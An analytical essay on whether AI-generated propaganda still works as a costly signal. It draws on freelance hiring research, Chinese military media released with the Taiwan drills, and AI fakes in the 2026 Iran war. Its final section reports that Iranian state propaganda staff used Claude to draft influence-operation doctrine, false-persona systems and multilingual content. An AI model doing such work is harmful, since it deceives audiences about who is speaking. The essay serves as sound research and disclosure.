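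To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if writing proposals took no effort, so employers learned nothing from them. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they were hired less often when employers relied more on price. Employers were hardly affected, since lower wages made up for hiring less able workers.

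Employers can look for other evidence. Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite research by Cui and colleagues that found the link between cover letter quality and callbacks fell by half after an AI writing tool became available, while employers gave more weight to work histories. Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* suggests live tests and short trial contracts. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, by Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026), shows that applicants' access to AI can reduce an evaluator's mistakes as well as increase them, so the damage is not inevitable.

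### From freelancers to governments

A proposal that takes ninety seconds to write contains little direct evidence of programming skill. Employers valued it because it showed that the worker had put some effort into applying. Similarly, according to the signaling theory of propaganda, citizens learn from the effort behind propaganda and ignore its claims. Within months of ChatGPT's release, employers began to discount tailored proposals. Foreign officials who know how little effort an AI video takes have the same reason to discount it.

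But foreign officials know much more about their rivals than employers knew about applicants. Over 99.9% of the applications came from workers who had never worked for that employer, while the US and Iranian governments have watched each other for decades. A government that stops learning from its rival's videos therefore loses less information than an employer who stops learning from proposals. The government may also take longer to notice that the videos have become uninformative. An employer soon finds out whether a freelancer can do the job, but a government that backs off in a crisis may never find out whether its rival would have fought.

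The biggest difference between freelancers and governments is what makes their signals costly. A freelancer's main cost was the time spent reading the post and writing the proposal, and AI removed most of it. A government may have other costs that AI does not reduce.

### Making people watch

Huang noted that it takes a strong state to impose crude propaganda on a whole country. Making the propaganda was probably never the expensive part. Veyne thought that loudspeakers in the streets of an authoritarian country matter more for being everywhere than for what they broadcast. The Abandoned Footnotes post *Propaganda as Signaling* raises the possibility that students in China's compulsory politics courses attribute their boredom to the government's ability to compel their attention. A chatbot could write the lectures, but it would not make students more willing to attend.

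Suppose that in the worked example, production accounts for 1 of the original cost of 4 and for 3 of the original cost of 15, and distribution accounts for the rest. AI cuts production costs by 90% and leaves distribution costs unchanged.

| | Production | Distribution | Total cost | Net gain from looking strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong government, before AI** | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| **Weak government, before AI** | 3 | 12 | 15 | −5 |
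| **Strong government, with AI** | 0.1 | 3 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| **Weak government, with AI** | 0.3 | 12 | 12.3 | −2.3 |

The weak government still stays out, and would even if production were free. The signal remains reliable despite AI as long as distribution alone costs a weak government more than the reputation is worth, but costs a strong government less than that. Vaccari's model includes a similar safeguard, a "hard signal" such as a supervised work trial, which AI cannot easily replace. If applicants can provide enough such evidence, weaker ones cannot imitate stronger ones, however good their AI is.

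At intermediate costs, only some weak governments run the campaign. Suppose distribution cost the weak government 6, for a total of 6.3, and the value of the reputation rose in proportion to citizens' confidence that a government running the campaign was strong. If every weak government ran it, confidence would fall to 50% and the reputation would be worth 5, so some would drop out. About six in ten would run it, and confidence would be 63%. The campaign would still be informative, but less so than before.

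This defence works well for a nationwide news programme or a compulsory class but badly for posts on a foreign platform, where a weak government can open an account as easily as a strong one and neither can make anybody watch. A large audience there may mean that users enjoyed the post, or that somebody paid for fake accounts to promote it.

### Staking a reputation

Issuing a public ultimatum has always required almost no resources. It is a costly signal because of the prospect of audience costs, which AI does not reduce. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* models a crisis in which leaders choose at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and the penalty for backing down grows as the public confrontation goes on. A leader would therefore risk little with a post at the start of a crisis, but could risk a great deal by repeating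 an ultimatum after weeks of public threats.

Suppose an irresolute leader who posts a threat would gain 10 on average from appearing resolved, but there is a 40% chance that the rival calls the bluff and the leader loses 30 by backing down. The expected loss of 12 exceeds the gain, so the leader does not post. A resolved leader would carry out the threat, and so does not face this loss. But if the public treats the post as a joke and the leader would lose only 10 by backing down, the expected loss falls to 4. The irresolute leader then posts as well, and the rival cannot tell from the post whether the leader is resolved.

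A government risks little by signing a post that makes no clear commitment, as with the Kharg video. AI may make even clear threats less binding. A government can easily pass off a comic video as a joke afterwards, and if it can produce a new threat every day, people have little reason to remember any one of them.

A signature can also matter because it connects the post to the sender's record. Patell and Guest, writing about promises of restraint, note that adversaries may be more inclined to believe a state with a history of restraint. The same reasoning should apply to threats. If a government's videos have usually come shortly before its strikes, a rival has good reason to take the next one seriously, even if it cost little to make. The rival can ignore it if nothing has usually followed the earlier videos.

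### Moving forces at the same time

A government that releases a video alongside a military exercise, as China has done with its Taiwan drills, is still paying for at least one costly signal, because AI does not make it much cheaper to send a fleet to sea. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) models mobilisation as a signal that both sinks costs and ties hands. He finds that bluffing remains possible in that case, unlike in models where a signal does only one of the two, so even a real deployment can leave a rival in doubt.

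The rival can already see the ships, so the video adds something only if it changes how the rival interprets them. For instance, the video might connect the exercise to a particular demand, or draw the attention of citizens who would be angry if the fleet went home having achieved nothing.

A video released before any ships move is informative only if the government rarely releases such videos without then moving ships. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is preparing to use force, and the rival releases such videos 90% of the time when it is preparing and 10% of the time when it is not. Seeing one should raise the official's estimate to about 69%. If videos become so cheap that the rival releases them 50% of the time when it is not preparing, seeing one should raise the estimate to only about 31%. A government that wants its videos to be taken seriously must therefore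 make them sparingly, which is harder when they cost almost nothing.

### When both sides want the message understood

Cheap talk can be believable when the sender would lose by misleading the receiver. Two warships in a narrow strait both want to avoid a collision, so each can believe the other's radio message about which way it is turning. In their conclusion, Galdin and Silbert similarly expect AI to do damage where people write to persuade, since everyone then wants to look as good as possible, but to help where people write to inform. For example, a freelancer could use it to explain which kinds of job they want, and would gain little by lying about that.

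A government's priorities are a rough political equivalent. Suppose a rival is willing to concede in one of two disputes, but not in both. The government has no reason to pretend to care more about the dispute that matters less to it, so the rival can learn from a free message which concession to offer. Such a message is less reliable about whether the government would go to war, because resolved and irresolute governments both want the rival to think they would. Their incentives differ only if looking resolved is dangerous, for instance because it might provoke the rival into attacking first. An irresolute government might then prefer to admit that it does not want a fight.

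Patell and Guest similarly regard diplomatic assurances as noisy but not worthless evidence. An adversary that hears officials consistently stress the same goals may reasonably revise its estimate of what they want. But this supports diplomacy more than it supports AI videos. A government that wanted its rival to understand its priorities would usually do better with a plain statement than with faked footage of an attack, which the rival might mistake for real.

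## Chinese military videos released with the Taiwan drills

The Eastern Theater Command is the part of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, that operates around Taiwan. When it holds a large exercise there, it also publishes videos, posters and cartoons under its own name, some apparently made with AI. Unlike the Kharg post, these releases accompany real ships and sometimes live rockets, which AI has not made cheaper. But Taipei and Washington can track the ships themselves, so it is less obvious what they could learn from the pictures.

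### Strait Thunder-2025A, April 2025

The command began joint exercises around Taiwan on 1 April 2025. The next day it launched drills named Strait Thunder-2025A in the middle and southern Taiwan Strait. State television footage in CCTV+'s *China-PLA Drills/Taiwan Strait* (2025) shows rocket launchers firing at targets. East of the island, the aircraft carrier Shandong and its escorts practised strikes on land and sea targets, according to The Independent.

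In a video posted on Weibo, the PLA compared its air and naval forces to the Monkey King, the hero of the classic Chinese novel *Journey to the West*. Taipei Times (2025) reported that the video mixed scenes from the video game *Black Myth: Wukong* with shots of PLA forces targeting Taipei 101, the city's tallest building. It also showed what looked like the armoured vehicles that protect Taiwan's president in an emergency. A second video portrayed President Lai Ching-te as a parasite, a cartoon bug dangling from chopsticks above a burning Taiwan. A poster the next day was captioned "Against the tide of history. Heading for a dead end".

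### Justice Mission 2025, December 2025

The December exercise began on the 29th, eleven days after the United States announced a record $11.1 billion arms package for Taiwan. A Reuters video script carried by Atlas News said it covered more area and came closer to the island than any of Beijing's earlier exercises. *Creeping Closer*, by Reed, Connell and Walberg, reconstructs it almost hour by hour for the Taiwan Security Monitor, a research project at George Mason University.

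On the first day, Taiwan's defence ministry counted 89 aircraft, 15 Chinese navy ships and 13 coast guard ships. On the second day, rocket artillery on the mainland fired into the sea north and south of Taiwan. The ministry counted 27 impacts, and Taiwanese media reported that ten landed inside the island's contiguous zone, which extends 24 nautical miles from the coast. No earlier live-fire exercise had come so close to the island. A Type 075 amphibious assault ship, a large vessel for landing troops, joined a drill of this kind for the first time.

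The command opened with a video in which an eagle turns into an attack drone and fish become frigates and destroyers. Seibt (2025), writing for France 24, described these scenes as AI-generated. The Washington Times (2025) reported on a PLA video, probably the same one, that showed swarms of small attack drones and robot soldiers armed with rifles. That evening the command released footage, titled roughly "So close, so beautiful, ready to come to Taipei at any time", that supposedly showed a military drone close to Taipei.

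Posters came out throughout the first two days. The first, which CGTN (2025) calls "Shield of Justice, Smashing Illusion", shows two shields bearing the Great Wall in front of Taiwan. The state newspaper *China Daily* described the posters' images as artistic renderings of what appeared to be American aircraft and vessels blocked outside the island (Zhao, 2025, *PLA conducts major drill near Taiwan*). Walberg's *Justice Mission–2025* describes the others. A sword strikes down into the island, hammers crush its northern and southern ends under the words "Seal Ports, Cut Lines", and coast guard ships block its harbours beside a pair of handcuffs. On another, arrows pierce worms that recall the April cartoon of Lai. The worms are green, the colour of his Democratic Progressive Party.

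### Which of these AI made

The evidence of AI use is strongest for the eagle and the fish, though it is a journalist's description, not a forensic finding. The Monkey King scenes probably did not involve generative AI, because China Media Project (2025) matched the animation to the video game. It is unknown whether AI made the parasite cartoon or the posters, since an illustrator could also have produced any of them quickly.

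The drone footage is the disputed case. Bruyas (2025), in *Taiwan dismisses China's Taipei 101 drone footage as AI-made*, reported that millions of people had seen it and that Taiwan's defence ministry denied the flight had happened. According to Lu, in *China Heightens Propaganda Efforts During Drills Around Taiwan*, the ministry argued that all the Chinese drones had stayed more than 24 nautical miles away. That argument does not establish whether the command generated the footage with AI, reused older pictures or filmed the city from a distance with a long lens.

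Whether the footage is real matters more for the Taipei video than for the one with the eagle. Viewers can understand that the PLA has drones and is threatening to use them without believing that a bird became a drone. The Taipei footage impresses people only if they accept that a Chinese drone got as close as the video shows. The flight was good evidence of capability if it happened; otherwise the video was a bluff. The signaling explanation assumes that viewers don't have to believe the content, so it does not cover the Taipei video, which Taiwan's government took more trouble to deny than anything else in the campaign.

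### What the drills showed without the pictures

Sending a fleet to sea costs money, but the exercise was not a pure sunk cost because, as Reed and colleagues point out, Justice Mission gave the PLA and the coast guard useful operational experience. A navy that needs practice would hold exercises whether or not its leaders were willing to fight, so the drill is better evidence of China's capabilities than of its resolve. The rocket fire was somewhat stronger evidence of resolve, since firing so close to another country's coast risks an accident that neither side wants.

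Beijing also limited that risk. Five of the eight exercise zones it declared overlapped Taiwan's territorial waters, but no Chinese vessel entered those waters. An official in Taipei could reasonably have learned as much from where the ships stopped as from the declared zones.

Taiwan could find all of this out without the command's media. On the first morning the command announced strikes on simulated targets in the Strait, but it released no footage of them and Taiwan's ministry reported no rocket impacts there. The next day the ministry counted the impacts itself. Chinese state media called the exercise a "cold start", meaning that the forces had gone into action without warning, which would have shown impressive readiness. But the ministry said its intelligence agencies had noticed unusual activity several days earlier.

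### What the pictures add

Suppose the drill leads an American official to raise their estimate of the chance that Beijing would fight over Taiwan from 20% to 25%. If the command releases dramatic media with every large drill, the release of a video should leave that estimate at 25%, because the command would have released it whether or not Beijing was serious. Only the video's content could then change the estimate.

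The videos' content might identify whom a drill is aimed at. In April the command singled out Lai, and in December it showed American aircraft turning back. But diplomats could already learn the target from official statements. Chinese officials tied the December drills directly to the arms package, and a spokesperson for the Taiwan Affairs Office, which handles Beijing's policy towards the island, called them a stern warning to separatists and "external interference", as China Daily Asia (2025) reported.

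Official descriptions matter when ships could be in an area for several reasons. According to the Taiwan Security Monitor, when the carrier Liaoning passed through the Taiwan Strait in April 2026, the command described the trip as part of long-range combat training. A year earlier it had presented the Shandong's exercise as part of a warning to Taiwan. Carriers look much the same on radar in either case, so even a one-sentence description written without AI can help observers tell a routine voyage from a threat.

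Walberg makes a stronger case for the posters. He argues that they laid out a theory of coercion in which China isolates Taiwan by cutting its trade, energy and data links, without having to land an army. On this view, analysts who only count aircraft miss early evidence of how Beijing thinks about a future crisis. This is plausible, but Chinese forces also practised a blockade during the exercise, so analysts could see much of the theory in the drills themselves.

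The posters are also harder to interpret than a plain statement. Walberg translates the slogan above the arrows as "Counter External Influence" and thinks the poster mainly warned Taiwanese people that foreign help would not protect them. In their joint report, Walberg, Reed and Connell translate the slogan as "control internally, charge outward" and write that the image suggests Beijing could suppress independence supporters while striking at outside powers. If specialists on the same project can interpret the poster in two ways, an official in Washington may not learn much from it either.

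The command also publishes such media when there is no drill. On 13 December 2025, the memorial day for the Nanjing Massacre, it released the song "The Sword March" and a poster warning against Japanese militarism. The accompanying video combined war films with footage of modern warships and missiles, according to CGTN's *China's PLA releases song, poster warning against resurging Japanese militarism* (2025). The song is unlikely to have been an early warning of Justice Mission, which followed 16 days later, because it came out before Washington announced the arms package.

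On 25 October 2026 the command marked Taiwan Recovery Day, a new Chinese commemoration, with a poster of a map and black-and-white photographs. An expert in Guo (2026), *PLA Eastern Theater Command releases first Taiwan Recovery Day poster*, took even this as a message that the PLA would deal forceful blows to any attempt at separation. Five days later Mark (2026), in *China triggers massive military drills around Taiwan following defense pact announcement*, reported large air and naval exercises around the island. Mark's report is from an investment blog, which is weak evidence for an event of that size. Even if the report is right, a poster issued for a scheduled commemoration would have given Taipei little warning of the exercises.

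### Whether the threats bind Beijing

A public threat can still be a credible signal of resolve if the leaders who make it would be punished at home for backing down. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe tested this in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019) with two survey experiments on Chinese citizens. One was about a hypothetical crisis, and the other reminded participants of selected recent events. Both measured approval of how the government handled its territorial and maritime disputes.

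Participants disapproved more of inaction when it followed an explicit threat to use force. Li and Chen (2018) similarly found, in experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, that respondents disapproved substantially of empty threats and commitments because they worried about China's international reputation. So Beijing can probably use public threats to make backing down harder for itself to some extent, as Weeks' account of authoritarian governments would suggest.

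But Weiss and Dafoe also found that citizens approved of bluster, meaning vague and ultimately empty threats. A government can therefore gain support at home by talking tough in general terms, even if it does nothing afterwards, which is close to the opposite of an audience cost.

The drill media look much more like bluster than like explicit threats. One December poster overlays Taiwan with targeting graphics and the question "How could you possibly pursue 'independence'?" None of the posters Walberg describes specifies what Lai would have to do for China to fire the missiles, or by when. Chinese viewers would struggle to name a promise Beijing had broken if nothing happened, and may simply enjoy the poster. An American official who knows about the experiments should therefore give the poster less weight.

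Weiss and Dafoe found that approval also rose when the government justified restraint by pointing to future success. The April caption about the tide of history could serve this purpose, because Beijing can wait without losing face if Taiwan's separation is bound to fail.

The drills may bind Beijing in a more limited way, by committing it to hold further exercises but not to fight. Reed and colleagues argue that China increasingly uses its large named exercises to punish specific American and Taiwanese actions. If people come to expect an exercise after each large arms sale, skipping one could look like weakness.

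### How people outside China respond

Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* reports an experiment that comes closer to measuring how public threats affect foreigners. In 2022, about 1,000 people in each of 11 countries, including Taiwan, read about an accidental clash with China that both governments were keeping secret, though China had already made threats in private. Participants estimated how likely China was to use force, impose economic punishment or back down. They then learned that Beijing had made the crisis public through a threatening official statement, a wave of online calls for war or mass street protests, and they gave their estimates again.

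Going public led 43% of participants to raise their estimate of China's resolve and 39% to lower it. In many countries, people took the official statement as a bluff and thought China less likely to use force than before, but also less likely to back down. They may have assumed that a government really planning to use force would prefer to do so out of public view. The experiment had no group that answered twice without any news, so some of these changes may have come from repeating the questions.

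Taiwanese participants, by contrast, came on average to see China as more resolved, both militarily and economically. But they also became more likely to favour sending military reinforcements to the scene. This is awkward for Beijing, because the videos apparently conveyed its resolve while making Taiwanese participants less willing to give way. These participants were members of the public, who don't command Taiwan's forces but do elect its leaders.

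Surveys about real Chinese pressure are consistent with this. *Stand Up Like a Taiwanese* used the 2016, 2019 and 2020 rounds of the Taiwan National Security Study and found that support for siding with the United States and Japan against China rose as Chinese coercion grew. After the August 2022 drills, a poll for Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, the government body that deals with China, found that 88.3% of respondents condemned them (Taipei Times, 2022). In August 2026, another council poll found that 70.5% saw recent Chinese coast guard patrols east of the island as ill will and 7.5% as goodwill (Focus Taiwan, *70% in Taiwan view Chinese coast guard patrols as 'ill will'*, 2026). The questions were about military pressure and patrols, so the results can't separate the effect of propaganda from the effect of the military activity itself. Respondents who condemned the drills may also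 have been frightened by them.

Justice Mission drew public statements from Japan, South Korea, the Philippines, Australia, New Zealand and several European governments, most of them expressing concern. Trump said he wasn't worried, while the State Department called on China to stop its military pressure. But Prospects & Perspectives' *'Tiger Head with a Snake Tail'* (2026), a Taiwanese commentary, found no significant change afterwards in American arms sales policy or Japan's policy on the Strait. Officials may have privately revised their view of Beijing's resolve and decided to keep arming Taiwan anyway, or to arm it faster. But if the aim was to make Washington hesitate, it is hard to find evidence that the exercise succeeded, let alone that the video helped.

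### Demoralising Taiwan or pleasing viewers at home

Many of the December posters were probably meant to demoralise people in Taiwan. They focus on ports and supply lines, and one includes the question of how Taiwan could pursue independence once China had cut off its supplies. Meanwhile, the Taiwan Affairs Office assured Taiwanese "compatriots" that the drills were not aimed at them. Walberg calls this combination a classic coercive move, since China threatens one course of action and offers people who reject that course a return to normal life.

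Demoralisation is a form of persuasion, since a poster of American planes turning back will demoralise someone in Taipei only if it convinces them that the Americans really would turn back. Taiwan's government seems to have understood the campaign this way. Ocon writes in *Taiwan's Response to "Justice Mission-2025"* that the government focused less on matching Chinese military moves than on the information environment, for instance by debunking claims of a blockade.

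The effort seems to have achieved little so far. TaiwanPlus' *China's Massive Maritime Exercise Fails To Intimidate Taiwanese Public* described the response to the December drills as nonchalant. After the April drills, Su Tzu-yun, a research fellow at a Taiwanese defence institute, told the Taipei Times that they had not disturbed the stock exchange. Both assessments come from Taiwan, where commentators have reason to play down a Chinese success, but the market evidence is less open to this bias because investors had money at stake.

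Su and the strategic studies scholar Lin Ying-yu both thought the April videos were mainly for viewers in China. Few Taiwanese follow Chinese state media, and the PLA had posted the videos on a Chinese platform. Lin suggested they were meant to appease Chinese nationalists after Taiwan deported a Chinese woman known for advocating a military takeover of the island. He thought psychological warfare against Taiwan was a secondary aim and unlikely to achieve much.

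This doesn't rule out a signal to foreign governments. Andrew Chubb and Frances Yaping Wang argued in 2023 that Chinese propaganda campaigns on foreign affairs can serve several purposes at once, including signaling to other states. Huang's theory also allows for a domestic signal, since Chinese viewers might conclude that a government able to surround Taiwan could easily suppress opposition at home.

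Su linked the videos to worries about the Chinese economy and to reports that the authorities had arrested senior officers, including Lin Xiangyang, commander of the Eastern Theater Command. Foreign officials who agree with him could take the next video as a sign of trouble inside China and keep judging the danger by the ships.

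## Iran's fabricated victories and crowds in 2026

The Taipei drone footage could impress only people who thought it was real, and so could a much larger body of AI-generated material about Iran in 2026. This material showed burning American warships, captured American soldiers and huge crowds cheering the Iranian government. Some of it came from the Iranian state, but much came from people with no known connection to the state.

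Iran's government had reason to want to look strong throughout 2026. Protests over inflation and the falling currency began in late December 2025 and became one of the most significant challenges to its authority in years, according to The Chenab Times' *Inside Iran's Turbulent January*. Full Fact's *Fake image of people cleaning blood off street in Iran shared online* notes that the authorities killed thousands of people in the January crackdown. On 28 February, the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran. AFP's *'Narrative war'* (2026) reported that the strikes quickly killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and that Iran responded with missiles and drones across the Middle East. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him.

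### The burning aircraft carrier

The fake that drew the most official attention showed the American aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire. Cai (2026), in *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation*, reported for Reuters that Iranian state media had claimed a hit on the ship. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, replied on 1 March that the missiles "didn't even come close".

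Tuquero (2026) checked two clips for PolitiFact in *Videos do not show missile strike on USS Abraham Lincoln* and did not connect either clip to the Iranian government. Reposts of the first carry the name of an Instagram account that no longer exists, and the deck in the clip does not match photographs of the real ship. The second clip had been online since June 2025 and may come from a video game. One X post claiming that Iran had sunk the carrier had 8 million views by midday on 2 March.

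NewsMeter's *Fact Check* found another AI clip of a carrier under attack that had been online since August 2025, six months before the war. It also mentions a video that Iran released as footage of its attack on the Lincoln, which was not independently verified. The state supplied the claim and perhaps some footage, while other people supplied the AI pictures. The state's material and the AI pictures made each other more believable, but none of these reports shows that Tehran ordered the pictures.

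### Missiles over Tel Aviv and captured soldiers

The origin of most of the other battle scenes is just as unclear. Dale (2026) catalogued fakes from the war's first two weeks for CNN in *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops*. They showed scenes such as a missile barrage on Tel Aviv, Iranian troops holding American special forces at gunpoint, and a downed American plane on parade in Tehran. Pro-Iranian accounts pushed several as propaganda, but Dale found it hard to tell why people had made many of the fakes.

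The Tel Aviv video appeared in more than 300 posts, which users shared tens of thousands of times, according to a BBC Verify analysis cited by the Saudi newspaper Okaz. Some viewers asked X's chatbot, Grok, whether the video was real, and in many cases it wrongly answered yes, Copeland reported in *AI-generated Iran war videos surge as creators use new tech*.

Money is one likely motive. X pays some users whose posts attract a lot of attention, and in early March it announced that it would suspend them from the scheme for 90 days if they posted unlabelled AI videos of armed conflict. In a later article on Iran's influence operations, Tuquero (2026) reported that Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, had seen accounts in India and Pakistan spreading false claims about the war, some of them apparently for profit. Users who post only for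 money are not trying to signal Iranian resolve.

Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, is more confident that the state was responsible. Its *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) says Tehran used AI images to exaggerate its military effectiveness, and lists nearly the same scenes as Dale. But Dale connected only one of them, a satellite image, to a publication linked to the Iranian government, and Recorded Future concedes in a separate note that it is uncertain whether the state produced the most viral content.

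It also cites Cyabra, a company that sells tools for detecting fake accounts. Cyabra identified 47 inauthentic accounts whose AI videos of American military funerals, distressed soldiers and grieving families had over 40 million views. Hundreds of these videos probably came from two or three prompts, which suggests a single producer, but that producer could equally have been a government or a business seeking views.

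There is better evidence that a smaller network was connected to the state. Researchers at Clemson University found about 60 accounts linked to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the main force protecting the Iranian government. The people running them had posed as Latina women in Texas and residents of the British Isles, among others, and switched to supporting Iran after the February strikes. According to Recorded Future, the network's posts included an AI image of a destroyed American base. The state was probably behind the posts, though the people running the accounts hid its role.

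### The satellite image in the *Tehran Times*

The clearest example of a state-controlled outlet publishing a fabricated victory comes from the *Tehran Times*, an English-language newspaper. At the start of the war, it posted two satellite pictures on X, presenting them as views of an American radar in Qatar before and after Iran destroyed it.

DW's *Fact check* (2026) found that two satellite pictures posted by a newspaper actually show an American naval base in Bahrain. The first matches a Google Earth image from February 2025, and in the second, buildings have changed shape. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) reported that a row of cars is parked in exactly the same positions in both. The second picture also contains Google's invisible watermark, so somebody made or edited it with one of Google's AI tools, though it is unclear whether that person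 worked for the newspaper. The post had more than 950,000 views, and the picture gained millions as it spread in several languages.

The newspaper used a fake image to illustrate a largely true story about Iranian capability. Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain, and genuine satellite images show the damage. Iran had probably also damaged the radar in Qatar, a system worth about $1.1 billion. The Aviationist (2026) judged that photographs posted in April were consistent with earlier satellite evidence of a hit on at least part of the radar.

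### Crowds for the government

During the January protests, Iranian state media aired a video of crowds lining an enormous national flag. Recorded Future, citing France 24 and others, reports that the video was AI-generated and came from a post TikTok had already labelled as AI. Someone outside the state media had apparently made it. The number of people who saw it is unknown.

Iran International's *Iran state media rally video draws online doubts* (2026) describes viewers pointing to inconsistencies in a rally video, possibly the same one, that state media had circulated. Iran International is a Persian-language broadcaster based abroad and critical of the government, so it had reason to publicise these doubts. But the government could not safely have assumed that nobody would check.

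The government's opponents also circulated fakes. According to Chopra (2026), NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, found seven AI videos of the protests, made by people on both sides, with a combined 3.5 million views. One showed women smashing a vehicle of the Basij, the paramilitary force helping to suppress the protests. One post of that video by government opponents had almost 720,000 views.

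A real crowd counts as credible evidence under Huang's theory because, to fill a city's streets, a government needs either many supporters or an organisation that can make people turn up. A government that was losing control might have neither, but it could still generate a crowd with AI. A viewer who recognises an AI crowd as fake therefore learns nothing from it about how many people the government can mobilise.

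The flag video might still discourage protest if enough people believe it, or think that others do. In Huang's 2018 experiment, Chinese participants expected state media to impress the average person more than it impressed them. An Iranian who saw through the video might similarly worry that the neighbours believed it and that few of them would join a protest. None of the reports on the video measured whether this happened. Iranians also had much stronger evidence of what the state would do to protesters, since it had just killed thousands of people.

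### A bluff about capability

By March Iran was firing missiles at Israel and at American bases, so there was little doubt that it was willing to fight. It was less clear how much damage it could do. Robert Farley, who teaches national security at the University of Kentucky, told PolitiFact that sinking a carrier would be "extremely difficult" because several layers of defences protect it. Genuine footage of the Lincoln burning would therefore have been strong evidence of Iranian capability.

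The fake is not a costly signal, because a country that couldn't hit a carrier could make it about as easily as one that could. The weaker country would also have more use for it, since the stronger one could film a real strike. Like the Kharg video, it doesn't commit a leader to any action. It can make Iran look stronger only to people who believe it, so it is an attempt at persuasion, even though it is about Iran's strength.

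Washington could learn much more about Iran's resolve from the missiles Iran had really fired than from the false official report of where they landed. The official claim, at least, was arguably a sign of resolve, because boasting of an attack on a ship with thousands of Americans aboard might provoke heavier retaliation, which an irresolute government would want to avoid. But the US Navy knew that the ship was undamaged, so it had no loss to avenge.

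The fakes could not fool the US military, so they must have been meant for people who couldn't check them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Iran made them "to lie to their own people". This is plausible for material on state television. In June 2025, during an earlier war with Israel, Iranian state media shared an AI image of a downed F-35 fighter. Lesser thinks such content is meant to raise public confidence in the country's defences. But videos on X and Instagram would have reached few Iranians during the internet shutdown, so their viewers were probably mostly foreigners.

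AI images of the war fooled some foreigners. Baig and Kietzmann (2026) reported in *Fact check* that the images had misled international media outlets, including their own employer, DW. Journalists traced several of the images to a photo agency called SalamPix. If trained editors can mistake AI images for photographs, a persuasion campaign does not need a very gullible audience. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, told CNN that people believed the war fakes and were amplifying them. However, view counts can't establish how many people believed them.

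State media also used AI to make the new Supreme Leader look strong without faking evidence. Mojtaba Khamenei was reportedly injured in the strike that killed his father, and by July he had not appeared in public. State media circulated an anime-style AI video, "Khamenei Is Back", in which he finds his father's ring in the rubble and directs missiles at Washington. The video was poor evidence of his condition, because it could have been made whether he was healthy or badly injured. A live speech would have been much better evidence, because a badly injured leader might have been unable to give one.

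### What happens when people find out

Exposure can turn a fabricated victory into evidence of weakness. Iran International's *Trump accuses Iran of AI-driven disinformation, dismisses battlefield claims* (2026) reported that on 15 March Trump called Iran "militarily ineffective and weak" but skilled at manipulating the media, and cited the pictures of the burning carrier. His argument has some logic, because a government that had really hit a carrier would have less need to fake a hit. But the inference works only if the government made or ordered the fake. If someone in another country made the video to earn money from X, it is not evidence of how well Iranian missiles work.

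Trump also dismissed real events. The same day, he said that Iran's "kamikaze boats" did not exist, although Reuters had verified images of explosive-laden Iranian boats apparently attacking two fuel tankers near the Iraqi port of Basra. At least one crew member died. He then said that pictures of 250,000 people rallying for Mojtaba Khamenei were AI-generated and that the rally had never happened. A brief Reuters search found no Western report with that figure, but Cai noted that many news organisations, including Reuters, had published photographs of crowds in Tehran after Khamenei became leader. According to Recorded Future, other people wrongly dismissed verified *New York Times* photographs of pro-government gatherings as AI-generated.

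Analysts have reason to trust pictures of huge rallies less once fakes are common. Suppose a foreign analyst initially sees a 50% chance that a huge rally took place. If convincing footage appears 90% of the time after a real rally and 10% of the time when there was none, seeing it should raise the estimate to 90%. If AI increases that 10% to 60%, the same footage should raise the estimate only to 60%. A real rally takes as much work to organise as before, but pictures of it are now less useful to the government as evidence of support. Iranian state media contributed to this problem in January by airing a fake crowd, which damaged a signal the government could send honestly.

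An analyst who distrusts footage of a rally should still look for other evidence before deciding that the rally never happened. A crowd in central Tehran has thousands of witnesses, and professional photographers can vouch for where they took their pictures. Trump went much further than doubts about the footage could justify.

Fakes undermined Iran's evidence of its losses as well. On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed more than 170 people, mostly children, according to officials. Preliminary investigations found that the United States was probably responsible. Iran's embassy in Austria illustrated the attack with an AI image of a child's bloody backpack. Some people later dismissed a real photograph of the victims' burial site as fake. Mahsa Alimardani, who studies Iran's information controls at the human rights organisation Witness, told Tuquero that exposing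 the state's fakes had helped people who denied the bombing. In her view, the government wanted to portray Iran as oppressed but militarily victorious, and its fakes made both claims easier to reject.

News that a fake has been exposed also reaches only some of the audience. During the war, satellite companies limited public access to detailed images to prevent their use for targeting, which made false pictures of damage harder to check. In September 2026, Payne (2026) debunked in *Fact Check* a burning-carrier video that had been online since at least March but that users were presenting as a new attack. Some people can therefore keep believing a bluff for months after it has made others more sceptical of everything Iran publishes.

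### Plans from three Iranian propaganda institutions

Public posts seldom reveal what their makers wanted to achieve, but internal plans may. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes three Iranian accounts that used Claude, the company's AI model, to plan influence operations until the company removed them. It attributed each to someone working in or for a state propaganda institution:

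- The Islamic Culture and Communications Organization (ICCO) belongs to the culture ministry and has a network of cultural attachés.
- The Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi province ran a "cognitive warfare command room" from a seminary in Mashhad.
- The Bina Cultural Observatory is part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization.

The users had Claude write doctrine manuals, campaign plans and systems for managing false personas, work that Anthropic thinks would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. The manuals explained, for example, when to amplify a post. Claude also turned official intelligence bulletins into content in six languages, and the users hoped to eventually work in 20.

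Much of the work disguised who was speaking. The ICCO user wrote that cultural attachés were "not to be the narrator, but the director" of the stories they promoted. In Mashhad, a content factory called Manjanegh, or "Catapult", employed dozens of activists to repackage the security services' public reports under personas with no visible link to them. During the war, the Bina user attributed false claims to Western research institutions, including RAND and Brookings.

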